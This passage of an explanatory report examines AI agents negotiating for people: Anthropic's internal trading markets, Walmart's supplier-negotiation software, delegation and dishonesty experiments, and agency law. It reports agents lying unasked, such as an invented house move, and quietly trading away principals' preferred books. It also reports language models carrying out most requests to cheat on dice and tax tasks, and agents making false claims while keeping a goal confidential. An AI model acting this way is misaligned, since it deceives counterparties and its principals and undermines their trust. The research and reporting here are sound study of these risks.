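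Experiments that give an agent its principal's exact values leave this problem out. An agent that does well in them may do noticeably worse for someone who has described their wishes in a few sentences, and better bargaining would not make up the difference.

### Ruthless and cooperative agents

Half of the book agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half were also supposed to see that everyone got a book they liked. Realtid reports that the ruthless agents did slightly better, by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often, according to *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* ("AI agents negotiate in your place"), Loupia's 2026 article for the French technology site Clubic. The Insider, a Russian news outlet, adds that they sometimes did so knowingly, so that each participant would get a book.

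The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. In a single market, one lucky early swap can change every later trade. Repeating the trading with software largely averages out that luck, and no group of employees would sit through dozens of repetitions. The choice of model again mattered more than the instructions. Loupia reports a gain of 0.12 from using Opus instead of Haiku, six times the gain from being ruthless.

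However, the score behind these figures uses Claude's own ranking of the books, as Loupia notes, so it measures how well an agent obtained the books that Claude thought the person would like. With a match of only 61% between Claude's ranking and the person's, some of the improvement would not reach the person. If the score rises evenly with rank and the same match applies to the books being traded, only about a third of the 0.12 improvement, or 0.04, would show up in the person's own ranking. This estimate is rough, but it fits the finding that missing information held the market back more than poor trading did.

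Whether the cooperative agents let their principals down depends on what those people wanted. Mark, who asked in the earlier market for an agent that would make him look nice, might have been glad to take a slightly worse book so that a colleague didn't go home with nothing. Someone else might have objected. In Project Swap, the researchers wrote the instruction to look after everyone. An agent that follows such an instruction without its principal's knowledge may give up a book that person would have wanted to keep. The average loss was small, and many participants would probably have agreed to it, but they couldn't agree without knowing about it.

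Anthropic appears to regard this as an open problem. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Realtid and The Insider, the company has been asking law firms how lawyers fight for a client while still respecting a fair outcome, and when an agent should check back with its user. A user who had signed a statement of the agent's task would at least have seen whose interests the agent would serve.

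### Colleagues trading through their employer's product

In both markets, Anthropic studied its own product with its own staff. Every agent was a Claude model, so the results do not show what happens when models from competing developers trade with each other. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* points out that the participants in Project Deal were technologically sophisticated volunteers and that nobody was trying to exploit them. They were also coworkers who would see each other again, so sellers were unlikely to disappear with the money. The $100 was a gift, which may have made people more relaxed about what their agents paid.

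These conditions probably make delegation look better than it would among strangers. The 46% of Project Deal participants who said they would pay for a similar service had volunteered to let an AI sell their things, and they worked for the company that makes the AI. A weak agent could do much worse in a market with professional traders than in an office of friendly coworkers. Anthropic itself mentions the risk that outsiders will trick agents into revealing information or taking unwanted actions.

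Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the main result, since it sells both models and charges more for the better one. That is a reason to want an independent replication, but not to dismiss the finding. The random assignment is sound, and Anthropic published details that do not help it sell agents, including the invented house move and the customers who could not tell that they had the weaker model.

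### Correcting an agent from its results

In *Who governs the swarm?* (2026), the physicist Andrea Baronchelli expects most dealings between agents to take place out of people's sight, and writes, "What reaches us is the outcome." In these two markets, the outcome revealed some mistakes but not others. The man with two snowboards knew immediately that something had gone wrong, and could tell his agent next time. The owner of the bike had no reason to complain about $38. A reader whose agent had given up a better book for the sake of the group would see only the book they got. People can't correct an agent if they are unable to judge the result, even if they have the right to intervene.

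Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that demand for market agents will depend partly on how users weigh the quality of decisions against the effort they save. Losing $2.50 on a $12 item to avoid haggling with a colleague is reasonable, and many people would gladly accept it. But to make that choice, they need some idea of how much they would lose.

A seller could get that idea from a comparison. Project Deal's parallel runs provided one by showing what another agent would have got for the same bike. A marketplace operator could run similar simulations and report the results to its users, or simply show what comparable bikes had sold for recently. In a market for books, the ranking exercise could come before the trading. The agent would show how it had ranked a few titles, and the reader would correct its mistakes. Ten titles take a minute or two to rank, and the corrections would supply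 some of the information the agents lacked.

Realtid summarises related suggestions from the Project Swap researchers, who note that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for a client and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. They write that AI agents may need a similar certificate and a test of whether the agent has understood its client. A duty to seek the best price might have helped the owner of the bike, and a test of understanding would help the readers. Neither would necessarily have prevented the second snowboard, because the agent understood what the man liked but needed to ask whether he wanted another one.

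## Supplier contracts negotiated by software

The agents in Anthropic's two markets represented people who had talked to them for five or ten minutes. Pactum, a company in California and Estonia that sells negotiating software to large firms, takes longer to learn what a client wants. Its chief executive, Martin Rand, told Grocery Dive in 2020 that about three analysts interview a new client for a week or more before the software contacts any of that client's suppliers.

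Pactum's best-known client is Walmart. *Fortune 50 Company to use Pactum AI for supplier negotiations* (D'mello, 2020) reported plans for a pilot with some of Walmart's small suppliers, and Walmart has since used the software in several countries. The software negotiates only for Walmart, and the suppliers' own staff read and answer its offers.

### A pilot with 89 suppliers

Large firms normally negotiate with only about a fifth of their suppliers, who account for around 80% of their spending. The rest generally get a standard, non-negotiable contract, according to *Procurement in the Age of Automation* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2023). Walmart Canada tried Pactum's chatbot with suppliers in this second group, who sold it shopping carts, fleet services and other things its stores use but do not sell.

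*How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, by Van Hoek, DeWitt, Lacity and co-authors (Harvard Business Review, November 2022), is the main account of Walmart's pilot. Michael DeWitt was a Walmart vice president, so the company was partly reporting on itself. Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023) relays the results. The pilot lasted three months and involved 89 suppliers, five buyers, and staff from Walmart Canada's finance, treasury and legal departments. Walmart aimed to reach agreement with 20% of the suppliers and did so with 64%, in an average of 11 days.

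Later reports give higher figures:

| | Pilot, reported in 2022 | Wider use, reported in 2022 and 2023 | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers that agreed to a deal | 64% | 68% | 68% or 72% |
| Average saving | 1.5% | 3%, or 7% to 10% | no figure for Walmart |
| Payment terms | 35 days on average | no average | 35 days longer on average |
| Suppliers that preferred the software to a person | no figure | about 75% | 80% or 82% |

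It is unclear whether the 64% is a share of the suppliers Walmart invited or of those that participated. Talking Logistics takes it as a share of the 100 invited, which would mean 64 deals. ASCM's *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart*, an article by the head of a supply chain trade association, takes it as a share of participants, which would mean 57 deals if all 89 took part. With 64 deals and 89 participants, the rate would be 72%. Pactum's product page, *Campaigns Agents*, gives 72% for Walmart in one place and 68% in another, but for a campaign with thousands of suppliers, so the match may be a coincidence.

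The share of invited suppliers that reach a deal can understate the agreement rate, because it counts suppliers that ignore the email and never negotiate. Pactum's *Capture savings your team could never reach* reports that 63% of the suppliers contacted across all the company's clients start a negotiation. The company's other product page puts typical "conversion" at 35% to 55%. If that means deals as a share of suppliers contacted, and both figures describe the same campaigns, between 56% and 87% of the negotiations that start end in a deal. Walmart's rate is well above the typical one, perhaps because few small suppliers would ignore an email from such a large customer.

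Talking Logistics and ASCM say that Walmart extended its payment terms *to* an average of 35 days, while Pactum describes an extension *of* 35 days. A supplier previously paid after 30 days would wait 35 days in the first case and 65 in the second. Pactum may be describing a later campaign, but it is worth checking which extension is meant before relying on the figure.

The savings are also hard to compare. Lidovky.cz's *Umělá inteligence nahrazuje už i nákupčí. S revolucí začal řetězec Walmart*, a Czech newspaper article relaying an April 2023 Bloomberg report, says Walmart had saved an average of 3% since late 2021. MIT Sloan Management Review gives 7% to 10% for the same year. The two averages may cover different contracts, because by then Walmart was also using the chatbot with medium-sized suppliers. Neither article explains how Walmart calculated its savings.

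Most of these numbers come from Walmart or Pactum, even when other outlets report them. PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot* attributes the 68%, the 3% and a claim that 83% of suppliers found the chatbot easy to use to a Pactum press release. MIT Sloan Management Review, citing the Harvard Business Review article, reports that 67% found it easy to use and 83% liked being able to make a counteroffer. One of these accounts seems to attach the 83% to the wrong question.

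### From the first email to a deal

The client's managers and buyers first choose which suppliers to approach. According to Kahn (2021), in *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*, they also tell Pactum's staff what they want on price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees, which of these they would trade for others, and which limits the software must never cross. Pactum uses the answers to build what Rand calls a value function, which puts a value on every combination of terms. Suppose a buyer considers 30 extra days to pay as good as a 2% discount. A 5% discount with payment after 30 days is then worth the same as a 3% discount with payment after 60 days, so the software can let the supplier choose between them.

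A person can start a batch of negotiations, or the software can start them on a set date or when sales or commodity prices change. Rand demonstrated the next steps for Grocery Dive by playing a cheese maker with a contract worth $100,000 a year. An email from the grocer invited him to discuss the deal, and a link opened the chat. The software showed him that he delivered on time 29% more often than his competitors but was 39% less profitable for the grocer. It suggested that the grocer could stock his cheese in 200 stores instead of 160.

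Rand asked to pay the grocer's rebates once a year instead of monthly, and the software asked for an 8.7% discount in return. He offered 3%, and the software lowered its demand, but not by enough. It then asked what else he could offer, such as exclusive rights to the cheese, smaller shipments or more time for the grocer to pay. He agreed to wait 60 days for payment instead of 30, the software lowered its demand to 4.8%, and he accepted. The demonstration also included an option to speak to one of the grocer's buyers.

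Like "Therapist 2.0" in the tournament, the software asks questions to find out what the other side would trade. Its makers give it less freedom than the tournament's agents had. MIT Sloan Management Review calls the outcomes of such tools deterministic, meaning that the client's settings fix which deals are possible and rule out surprises. Walmart's pilot also took place before the release of ChatGPT. Its results are evidence about a chatbot with firm limits, but little evidence of how a language model would do with a prompt and a budget.

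### People set the limits and the software does the talking

In Walmart's hybrid arrangement, people choose the suppliers, the aims and the acceptable trades. Once the negotiation begins, the buyer steps out of the process, as MIT Sloan Management Review puts it, and the software deals with the supplier's representative. Darren Carithers, a Walmart senior vice president, said in 2023 that Walmart enters its requirements and the software reports the result at the end.

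The players who used an AI adviser in the chip game could change each offer before anyone saw it. Walmart's buyers make their decisions earlier, for a whole group of suppliers at once. This saves far more time, but a mistake in the settings can affect hundreds of contracts before a buyer notices.

Firms differ on who approves the final deal. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) draws on more than six years of research to describe stages from assistance to full automation, much like those of INSEAD Knowledge. The shipping company Maersk is in between, because an expert approves the final agreement. The paper's example of full automation is Walmart, which lets AI negotiate replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval. Those deals are fully delegated, although people designed the system.

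Tim Baarslag, who studies negotiating software at the Dutch research institute CWI, says in the institute's *Negotiating with a robot* that at companies using such software, the bot advises a person, who has the final say on the price. He expects this to change gradually. His description of current practice fits Maersk better than Walmart's replenishment deals.

### The alternative was often no negotiation

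An experiment would normally compare the software with a human negotiator, but many of these contracts didn't have one. Pactum's *The Procurement Campaign That Gets You Better Commercial Terms* (2026) attributes the money firms lose on old contracts to "negotiations that never happen" rather than to bad negotiating. This is a sales argument, but it fits Walmart's fixed terms for small suppliers. Software that bargains worse than an experienced buyer can still be worth using on a contract no buyer would have negotiated, as long as it brings in more than it costs.

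An impasse also does less harm here than in most of the experiments. Two firms that fail to renegotiate a contract that is still running normally carry on under the old terms, whereas neither side gets anything from talks over a chair that doesn't sell. The failure to reach a deal with roughly one in three suppliers therefore did Walmart little harm, apart from any irritation the chatbot caused them.

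Whether the gains cover the costs depends mostly on scale. Kahn reports that in 2021 Pactum charged $120,000 a year plus either $600 to $6,500 for each successful negotiation or a quarter of the first year's gains, with the annual fee deducted from that share. Suppose 64 suppliers that each sell Walmart $100,000 of goods a year agree to terms that save it 1.5%. Walmart would save $96,000, which is less than the annual fee. If it approached 2,000 such suppliers and 64% agreed to the same terms, it would save $1.92 million and Pactum's share would be $480,000. These figures leave out the staff time needed to set up the system and the benefit to Walmart of paying later.

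If Pactum charges a fee for each successful negotiation, it earns more by reaching more agreements, even if the deals are barely better than the old contracts. If it takes a share of the gains instead, its earnings depend on how much the deals are worth to the client.

The reported savings do not show how much the software contributed. Some suppliers might have agreed to the same terms if Walmart had sent a letter with three options and a box to tick. Walmart could find out by randomly assigning a few hundred neglected suppliers to get the chatbot, the letter, an hour with a buyer, or nothing. The last group would show how much prices change without any of these approaches. The published pilot figures can be compared only with the 20% target, which was a guess about what the chatbot would do.

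An article in MIT Sloan Management Review compares automated with traditional negotiation and reports that Walmart International gained 5% or more in additional value on over $7 billion of spending. But much of the article is about electronic auctions, in which up to 150 suppliers bid for Walmart's business at once. Competition between bidders can lower prices without skilful bargaining, so the figure is not a fair measure of the chatbot.

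### How much authority firms give the software in 2026

Pactum says more large firms have since adopted its software. Startups Magazine's *Pactum secures $54M in Series C funding to scale agentic AI* reported in 2025 the company's claims that it had added more than 25 large customers, including Honeywell and Novartis, and that the spending its agents handled had risen by 489%. In May 2026, Pactum (2026) announced a joint presentation with the drug maker AstraZeneca, which it says now uses its agents.

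Pactum reports that the agents running its mass campaigns have conducted more than 50,000 negotiations and obtained more than $21 million in discounts, or about $420 per negotiation. Some of those negotiations failed and others were mainly about payment dates, so the average successful discount is probably larger. Even so, $420 is less than the lowest fee that Kahn reports for one successful negotiation in 2021. At Honeywell, Pactum counts over 2,500 negotiations covering nearly $500 million of spending, or around $200,000 each. These contracts are larger than the cheese maker's but still small for a company of Honeywell's size.

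Pactum says that its agents close deals within the client's limits, that DocuSign then automates the signing, and that anything outside the limits goes to a person. When Pactum launched a tool for checking purchase requests in March 2026, it said that buyers could do the negotiating themselves or leave it to the software (Pactum, 2026).

Other vendors keep people more closely involved. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) describes Duvo.ai, a European company whose software estimates what a product should cost, based on materials, wages and transport, and then accepts or rejects a supplier's price. If the supplier gets angry or turns down too many offers, the software alerts the retailer, and a person replies. Duvo.ai's chief executive, Tomas Cupr, says, "You cannot expect this to be fully autonomous." Jason Busch of Gain, an Israeli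 company with a similar product, advises clients to keep a person involved even after they come to trust the software, and to decide how often that person should check in.

Duvo.ai's rule covers cases that a price limit doesn't, because a supplier can be furious about an offer well within the client's limits. A buyer might rather give up a 2% discount than lose that supplier. Baarslag says AI still has trouble judging what a supplier relationship is worth, for example when a concession now would secure orders later.

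PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone use AI negotiators at scale to agree binding terms, but that rules for governing the agents lag behind. Revilla and Saenz say that the company, not the software, is responsible when an AI tool makes a mistake, which is a separate question from who is legally bound by the deal.

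### What suppliers think of it

Suppliers reportedly like negotiating with the software. In 2020, Rand said that over 70% of those who had used it wanted to talk to the bot again. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* put Walmart's figure at about 75% in 2023. In 2026, Procurement Magazine gave 80%, Pactum gave 82%, and Pactum's *5 Reasons Why Suppliers Prefer Negotiating with AI* gave 85% for an unnamed global retailer.

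None of these sources explains who answered the survey or what it asked. If the 82% were a share of the suppliers that started a negotiation, and 63% of those contacted did so, about 52% of all suppliers contacted would have expressed that preference. A small firm may also hesitate to tell a large customer that it dislikes the customer's new system.

There are still good reasons to believe that many suppliers prefer negotiating with software. Rand says that a buyer who does find time for a small supplier is usually in a hurry, while software lets the supplier take as long as it likes. Most small suppliers welcomed their first chance to negotiate with Walmart, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. But their alternative to the chatbot was often no negotiation, so their reaction is little evidence of how they would compare it with an attentive buyer.

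Some suppliers would rather talk to a person. Carithers compared the chatbot to self-checkout, which some customers love while others prefer a cashier, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Gizmodo. Kahn notes that a supplier might take offence at having to negotiate with a bot, and can't get a better deal from it by taking a buyer to dinner. Few small suppliers ever had that opportunity, so most of them lose little, and those who compete with a buyer's friends may benefit. However, a teaching case on Walmart and Maersk from the Thunderbird School of Global Management mentions difficulty in maintaining supplier relationships.

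A supplier can reach a person only if the customer allows it. Rand's demonstration included that option, but he said human involvement "depends entirely on the use case". A small firm that misunderstands a clause, or has a problem the menu doesn't cover, needs the option more than a large one with its own lawyers.

### Whether a smaller supplier gains

A supplier can like the process and still get a poor deal. The cheese maker in the demonstration gave a discount of 4.8%, or $4,800 a year on sales of $100,000. If the additional stores raised its sales by a quarter, the discount would cost $6,000, and the cheese maker would come out ahead only if it kept more than 24 cents of each dollar of sales after the costs of making and delivering the cheese. But the software's message was only that the grocer could "potentially" add those stores, and if it never does, the cheese maker will have cut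 its price without gaining those sales.

The cheese maker also has to wait 30 days longer for its money. On sales of $100,000 a year, the grocer would owe it about $8,200 more at any given time, and a small firm might have to borrow that amount. Pactum advertises later payment to buyers as a way to free up cash. Walmart says its US businesses spent $67.4 billion with small suppliers in its 2026 financial year. If, hypothetically, it paid all of them ten days later, it would have about $1.8 billion more cash on hand.

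MIT Sloan Management Review reports that Walmart's suppliers gained earlier payment, better termination conditions or opportunities to grow. Early payment can cost suppliers money, though. In one example on Pactum's site, a supplier can choose payment after 120 days or payment on day 10 through the buyer's financing program. Elsewhere, Pactum describes discounts in return for early payment. A supplier that used to be paid after 30 days could therefore pay to avoid a delay that the buyer had just introduced.

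Pactum denies that suppliers get worse terms from AI, arguing that every supplier goes through the same process under the same criteria. Equal treatment protects suppliers from favouritism, but the client sets the criteria, which could be equally hard on everyone. According to Kahn, the software looks for the best overall result for the large company while trying to give the supplier a satisfactory deal. A seller who needs at least 60 might find 65 satisfactory, although the buyer would have paid 100. ASCM also warned that less flexible terms might be unfair to Walmart's partners, at a time when retailers were regaining power over suppliers.

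If a supplier can keep its old contract by saying no, it should agree only to terms it prefers. That protection is weaker if the supplier fears losing Walmart's business. A supplier that refuses may also be asked again, because Pactum's clients can do so with one click. This takes the buyer almost no effort, but the supplier has to find time to answer.

The software can also draw on far more negotiations than a small supplier can. Rand compares each negotiation to an A/B test, which tries two versions to see which works better, and says the system improves with each one. A cheese maker that renegotiates once a year learns little about what the grocer would accept. Similarly, the side with the weaker agent got worse prices in Anthropic's first market, but a firm without an agent at least has a person who knows its business.

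By 2020, some larger suppliers had approached Pactum about using the software themselves. Rand expected that once both sides had it, they might renegotiate weekly or even daily as commodity prices moved. A large supplier's software could keep up, but a small supplier might have to assign somebody to answer the emails.

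## Honesty when people act through an AI agent

Walmart's buyers set the limits and leave the conversation with the supplier to software. A principal who hands over the conversation may also find it easier to profit from a lie. Suppose the buyer with a limit of 100 tells an agent to get the item as cheaply as possible, and the agent falsely tells the seller that another shop is offering it for 70. The seller comes down to 75, and the buyer gains from a lie they neither told nor asked for. Psychologists have found conflicting evidence on whether this moral distance, the separation between a person and the wrong that someone else does for them, makes people behave worse.

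### Reporting dice rolls through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments. In the basic task, participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each one. They earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on up to six. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reports paid 35 cents and reporting ten sixes paid 60.

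The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways. Some wrote rules for what the program should report for each possible roll. Others chose one of three sets of example reports for it to learn from, which were honest, sometimes inflated, or all sixes. The rest set a goal on a seven-step dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second experiment with 801 people, those offered a program could instead report the rolls themselves. About half delegated, and they were about as honest as the people who had no choice. In a later experiment, people wrote their instructions in plain language.

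| How people reported | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | about 95% |
| Through explicit rules | about 75% |
| Through examples | about 50% |
| Through a general goal | about 15% |
| Through plain-language instructions | about 75% |

The 15% figure may exaggerate how many people set out to cheat. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who chose a setting at random would have looked honest 14% of the time. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the average numbers reported, but random settings would have raised those averages too.

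The researchers had not expected honesty to fall from 95% to 75% when people wrote explicit rules and so couldn't claim not to know what the program would do. Perhaps writing a rule about a roll that hasn't happened yet feels less like lying than misreporting one that is still on the screen.

### Why a vague goal makes cheating easier

To cheat with rules, a participant had to write one such as "if the die shows one, report six". A participant using the dial only had to turn it towards profit, and the program then changed randomly chosen rolls until the total reached the target for that setting. This participant got the money without choosing any false reports, and could think of the instruction as a request for profit. Köbis and colleagues argue that this plausible deniability reduces the discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest or being seen that way by others.

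People can have deniability even when they know what the program will do. When the researchers asked a separate group what the program would do after learning from each set of examples, the most common answers were correct.

It is less certain that people cheated because they felt less responsible. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about guilt and responsibility but found no clear pattern in the answers. People may also have taken a "maximize profit" setting on a dial as permission to use it, since the experimenters put it there. The plain-language results partly support this explanation. People who wrote their own instructions could be as vague as they liked, yet only about 25% asked for cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules.

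### Human agents refused more often

In the plain-language experiment, 390 principals each wrote one instruction for a human agent and one for an AI agent. The researchers found no clear evidence that principals asked the AI to cheat more. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. Human agents often reported the true rolls, although they could earn five cents for each report that matched what the principal wanted. Across this task and a later one about taxes, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of such requests.

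Of every 100 principals, about 15 asked for full cheating. Human agents would carry out four to six of those requests, while GPT-4 would carry out nearly all of them. Switching from human agents to GPT-4 would therefore more than double full cheating, even if the principals were just as honest.

In the tax task, cheating took money from an identifiable victim, the Red Cross. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and a 35% tax on the declared amount went to the charity. On average, the 695 principals wanted AI agents to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. The AI agents obeyed about 60% of the requests for full cheating. The researchers suggest that models were more cautious here because tax evasion breaks a well-known rule.

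They also tested warnings. In the die-roll task, three of the four models still cheated in most cases after a general reminder about fairness and integrity. Only a flat ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the principal's own instructions, got all four to report honestly most of the time, and a principal who wants to cheat is unlikely to add one.

These models are now old, and newer ones differ widely from each other. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) placed seven recent models in teams and recorded how often they cheated on a task. With a silent teammate, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash always did, and the other three cheated in roughly 80% of cases. Cheating on a task is different from obeying a principal who asks for dishonesty, so these figures can't be compared with the 98%. But they make it hard to generalise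 about how honest AI agents are.

In an experiment in *Trilemma* (2026), AI agents pursued a goal for an employee while keeping the reason for it confidential. Of 100 agents running on five models, 30 made false claims. When the researchers added a paragraph asking for honesty, 28 still did, and others misled without stating anything false. The agents could have refused to explain instead. A negotiating agent that knows its buyer's limit is in a similar position when a seller asks how high it can go.

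### Deciding in advance can make people more cooperative

*Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) suggests that acting through a machine can also improve behaviour. The experiments involved 1,225 volunteers, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019).

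Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment. Ninety-six Americans played a simulation in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, their car came to a stop and they decided whether to run the air conditioning. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each person does better by running it, but all of them do better if everyone saves energy. Half decided in the moment, and half programmed their car beforehand. Those who programmed it were significantly more likely to turn the air conditioning off.

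Later experiments with larger samples found the same result, even when people could change their minds at any time and whether or not the other players cooperated. De Melo and his co-authors attribute the result to distance from the immediate reward. Someone planning a journey can give more thought to how using the air conditioning affects everybody than someone sitting in a hot car who wants cool air now. Gratch says in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* that the team had expected the reverse, because earlier research suggested that acting through a human representative would make people more selfish.

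The same three researchers had already studied bargaining in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (2018). Participants specified in advance how an agent should respond to every possible offer, and their agents treated others more fairly than people did when acting for themselves. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that delegation also encouraged cooperation in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

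### Which tactics people approve in a negotiating agent

Gratch also worked on a study that seems to contradict his research with de Melo. Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, asked people to rate 17 negotiating tactics from 1, "I would never authorize this", to 7, "I would certainly authorize this". The average ratings in their three studies fell within these ranges:

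| Tactic | Example | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding information | Hiding your real limit | 5.1 to 5.2 |
| Tough bargaining | Opening with an extreme demand | 5.0 to 5.2 |
| Positive emotion | Expressing sympathy | 4.9 to 5.2 |
| Misrepresentation | Exaggerating your alternatives | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Negative emotion | Showing anger to win concessions | 3.2 to 3.7 |

In the first study, 741 people imagined negotiating over something important, such as a house or a car. The researchers told some that they would negotiate themselves and others that they would program an agent. On a combined scale for deception, the people programming an agent averaged 4.17 and the others 3.86. The difference is statistically significant but only about a quarter of a standard deviation. A second study of 173 people found a similar gap, 4.00 against 3.74, but in a sample that small it could be due to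 chance.

The combined scale includes withholding information and showing negative emotion as well as lying. The combined score therefore doesn't show whether people programming an agent were more willing to let it lie or only more willing to let it withhold information. People with more negotiating experience approved of more deception when they expected to negotiate themselves, but experience made little difference among those programming an agent. The idea of using an agent seems to have made beginners about as tolerant of these tactics as experienced negotiators already were.

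In the third study, 190 people rated the tactics as instructions for their own agent, bargained for ten minutes with what they believed was another participant's agent, and then rated the tactics again. Some faced a tough agent that began by demanding nearly everything, and others faced a fair one. Neither kind lied or withheld information. Approval of deception fell from 4.30 to 3.99 after people bargained with a fair agent. It rose from 4.10 to 4.32 after they bargained with a tough one, but that rise could be due to chance. The two changes differed significantly. The agent's politeness or rudeness had no reliable effect.

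The evidence that fair treatment made people less willing to deceive is stronger than the evidence that hard bargaining made them more willing, which is the finding Mell and colleagues emphasise. The groups also started at different levels, and the 0.33-point gap between them afterwards is small enough that it could be due to chance on its own. Everyone in the study was instructing an agent, so it did not test whether people who negotiate in person would react differently.

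### What could reconcile the results

Deciding in advance can't be the full explanation, because the participants who wrote rules for the die-roll program also decided in advance, and they were less honest than people who reported each roll as it came up.

The kind of temptation may matter more. In the car experiment, the selfish choice was tempting because its reward was immediate, and planning ahead made it less so. In the die-roll task, people who cheated without delegating had to state something they could see was false, and delegation spared them that discomfort. Bargaining involves both kinds of temptation. A buyer angry at an insulting offer may walk away from a good deal, and a buyer talking to the seller may be too embarrassed to invent a rival shop. Using an agent could then make the same buyer less spiteful and less honest. This explanation fits the main findings, but none of these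 experiments tested it.

Mell and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how fully people specify the agent's behaviour. Someone who writes down a response to every possible offer has to consider each unfair outcome, whereas someone who approves a general tactic can more easily excuse them. The die-roll results fit this explanation, since people were much more honest when they gave the agent explicit rules than when they gave it a general goal. But even with explicit rules, they were less honest than people who acted in person. In de Melo's bargaining experiments, people who used explicit rules behaved more fairly than those who acted in person.

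Experience could explain another part of the disagreement. People who program an agent before meeting any opponent may plan to be generous, then change their minds after one demands nearly everything. In the car experiments, though, people who programmed their vehicle stayed more cooperative even when the other players competed.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations with one bargaining task and three groups. One group would negotiate in person, another would specify a response to every offer, and the last would give an agent a one-line goal. The researchers would have to score lies separately from the fairness of the offer, because an agent can make a fair offer and still lie to get it accepted.

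### From dice to prices

In the die-roll task, an honest report is simply the number on the die, but negotiators may keep some things to themselves. The buyer with a limit of 100 can decline to reveal it, and few sellers would object. Saying "I can't pay more than 80" is false, though many negotiators would call it an ordinary bluff. Inventing an offer of 70 from another shop is a lie about a fact, which the seller may rely on when deciding whether to accept 75. Mell's participants made a similar distinction, rating withholding about one and a half points higher than misrepresentation.

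A general goal also means something different in a negotiation than in the die-roll task. The die-roll program could raise its principal's earnings only by misreporting, so asking it to favour profit was asking it to cheat. An agent told to get the best price can do so honestly, such as by asking questions or comparing shops. The share of people who chose profit on the dial is therefore a poor estimate of how many buyers want their agents to lie. But even an innocent instruction leaves the agent to decide whether lying is acceptable. The agent that invented a house move in Anthropic's second-hand market apparently did so unasked.

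Choosing an agent by its record may also encourage dishonesty. In another study by Köbis and colleagues, principals who could see agents' past die-roll reports preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Those principals could recognise the cheating from the reports, but a buyer who compares negotiating agents only by the prices they obtain might pick the one that lies most without realising it.

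The die-roll and tax tasks had no counterpart who could ask questions, check a claim or refuse to deal again. In a negotiation, a seller can ask for the name of the other shop, and a supplier who catches a customer's agent lying may remember it at the next contract renewal. These risks should discourage some lies, particularly between firms that deal with each other often, but they may do little in a single sale to a stranger.

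People may also be less honest when the other side is a machine. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite an experiment by Cohn and co-authors in which people cheated about three times as much when they interacted with a machine as with a person. In *Decoding Negotiation Dynamics*, Jahan and Mell study this question in bargaining by varying whether people believe their opponent is a human or an AI. If the pattern holds there, a buyer who sends an agent might benefit from the agent's lies but also hear more lies from sellers.

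The buyer's moral responsibility for an offer the agent invented depends partly on what the buyer knew, whatever their legal liability. With full delegation, the buyer may see only the price of 75. If they read the messages before approving the deal and recognise that the other shop doesn't exist, they share responsibility for the lie.

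## Who is bound by a deal that an AI agent makes

Suppose a buyer tells an AI agent to pay no more than $500 for a used camera, and the agent agrees to pay $700 before the buyer sees the price. The seller expects the $700, and the software has no money of its own. Courts have long dealt with this problem when the agent is a person, but only part of the law they apply to those cases fits software.

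### When the agent is a person

A human agent can commit a principal through actual or apparent authority. Actual authority is what the principal gave the agent, in words or by implication. A broker told to buy a camera for up to $500 has actual authority to pay $480, and probably to arrange delivery as well. Apparent authority arises when something the principal said or did leads the other side to reasonably believe that the agent can make the deal. The agent's own claim to have authority isn't enough. If the buyer has introduced the broker as the person who handles their purchases, and the seller therefore reasonably believes the broker can agree to $700, the buyer has to pay $700 even though they had privately told the broker to spend no more than $500.

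The buyer can then recover the loss from the broker. Agents owe their principals loyalty, so the broker can't take a secret payment from the seller. Agents must also act with care and follow their principals' instructions.

A seller who knew about the limit could not reasonably have believed that the broker was allowed to exceed it. The buyer then owes nothing, unless the buyer later approves the deal.

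### What carries over to software

Deborah DeMott, who drafted the standard American summary of agency law, argues in a forthcoming article that an AI agent is not an agent in this sense (reviewed in Mik 2026, *A Warning on Agentic AI*). Agency is a relationship between two persons who consent to it, and the agent must have assets to pay for losses it causes. DeMott regards agentic AI as a tool that a developer creates and a user deploys. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit likewise expects that courts won't treat AI agents as independent legal actors, since software can't pay damages or appear in court.

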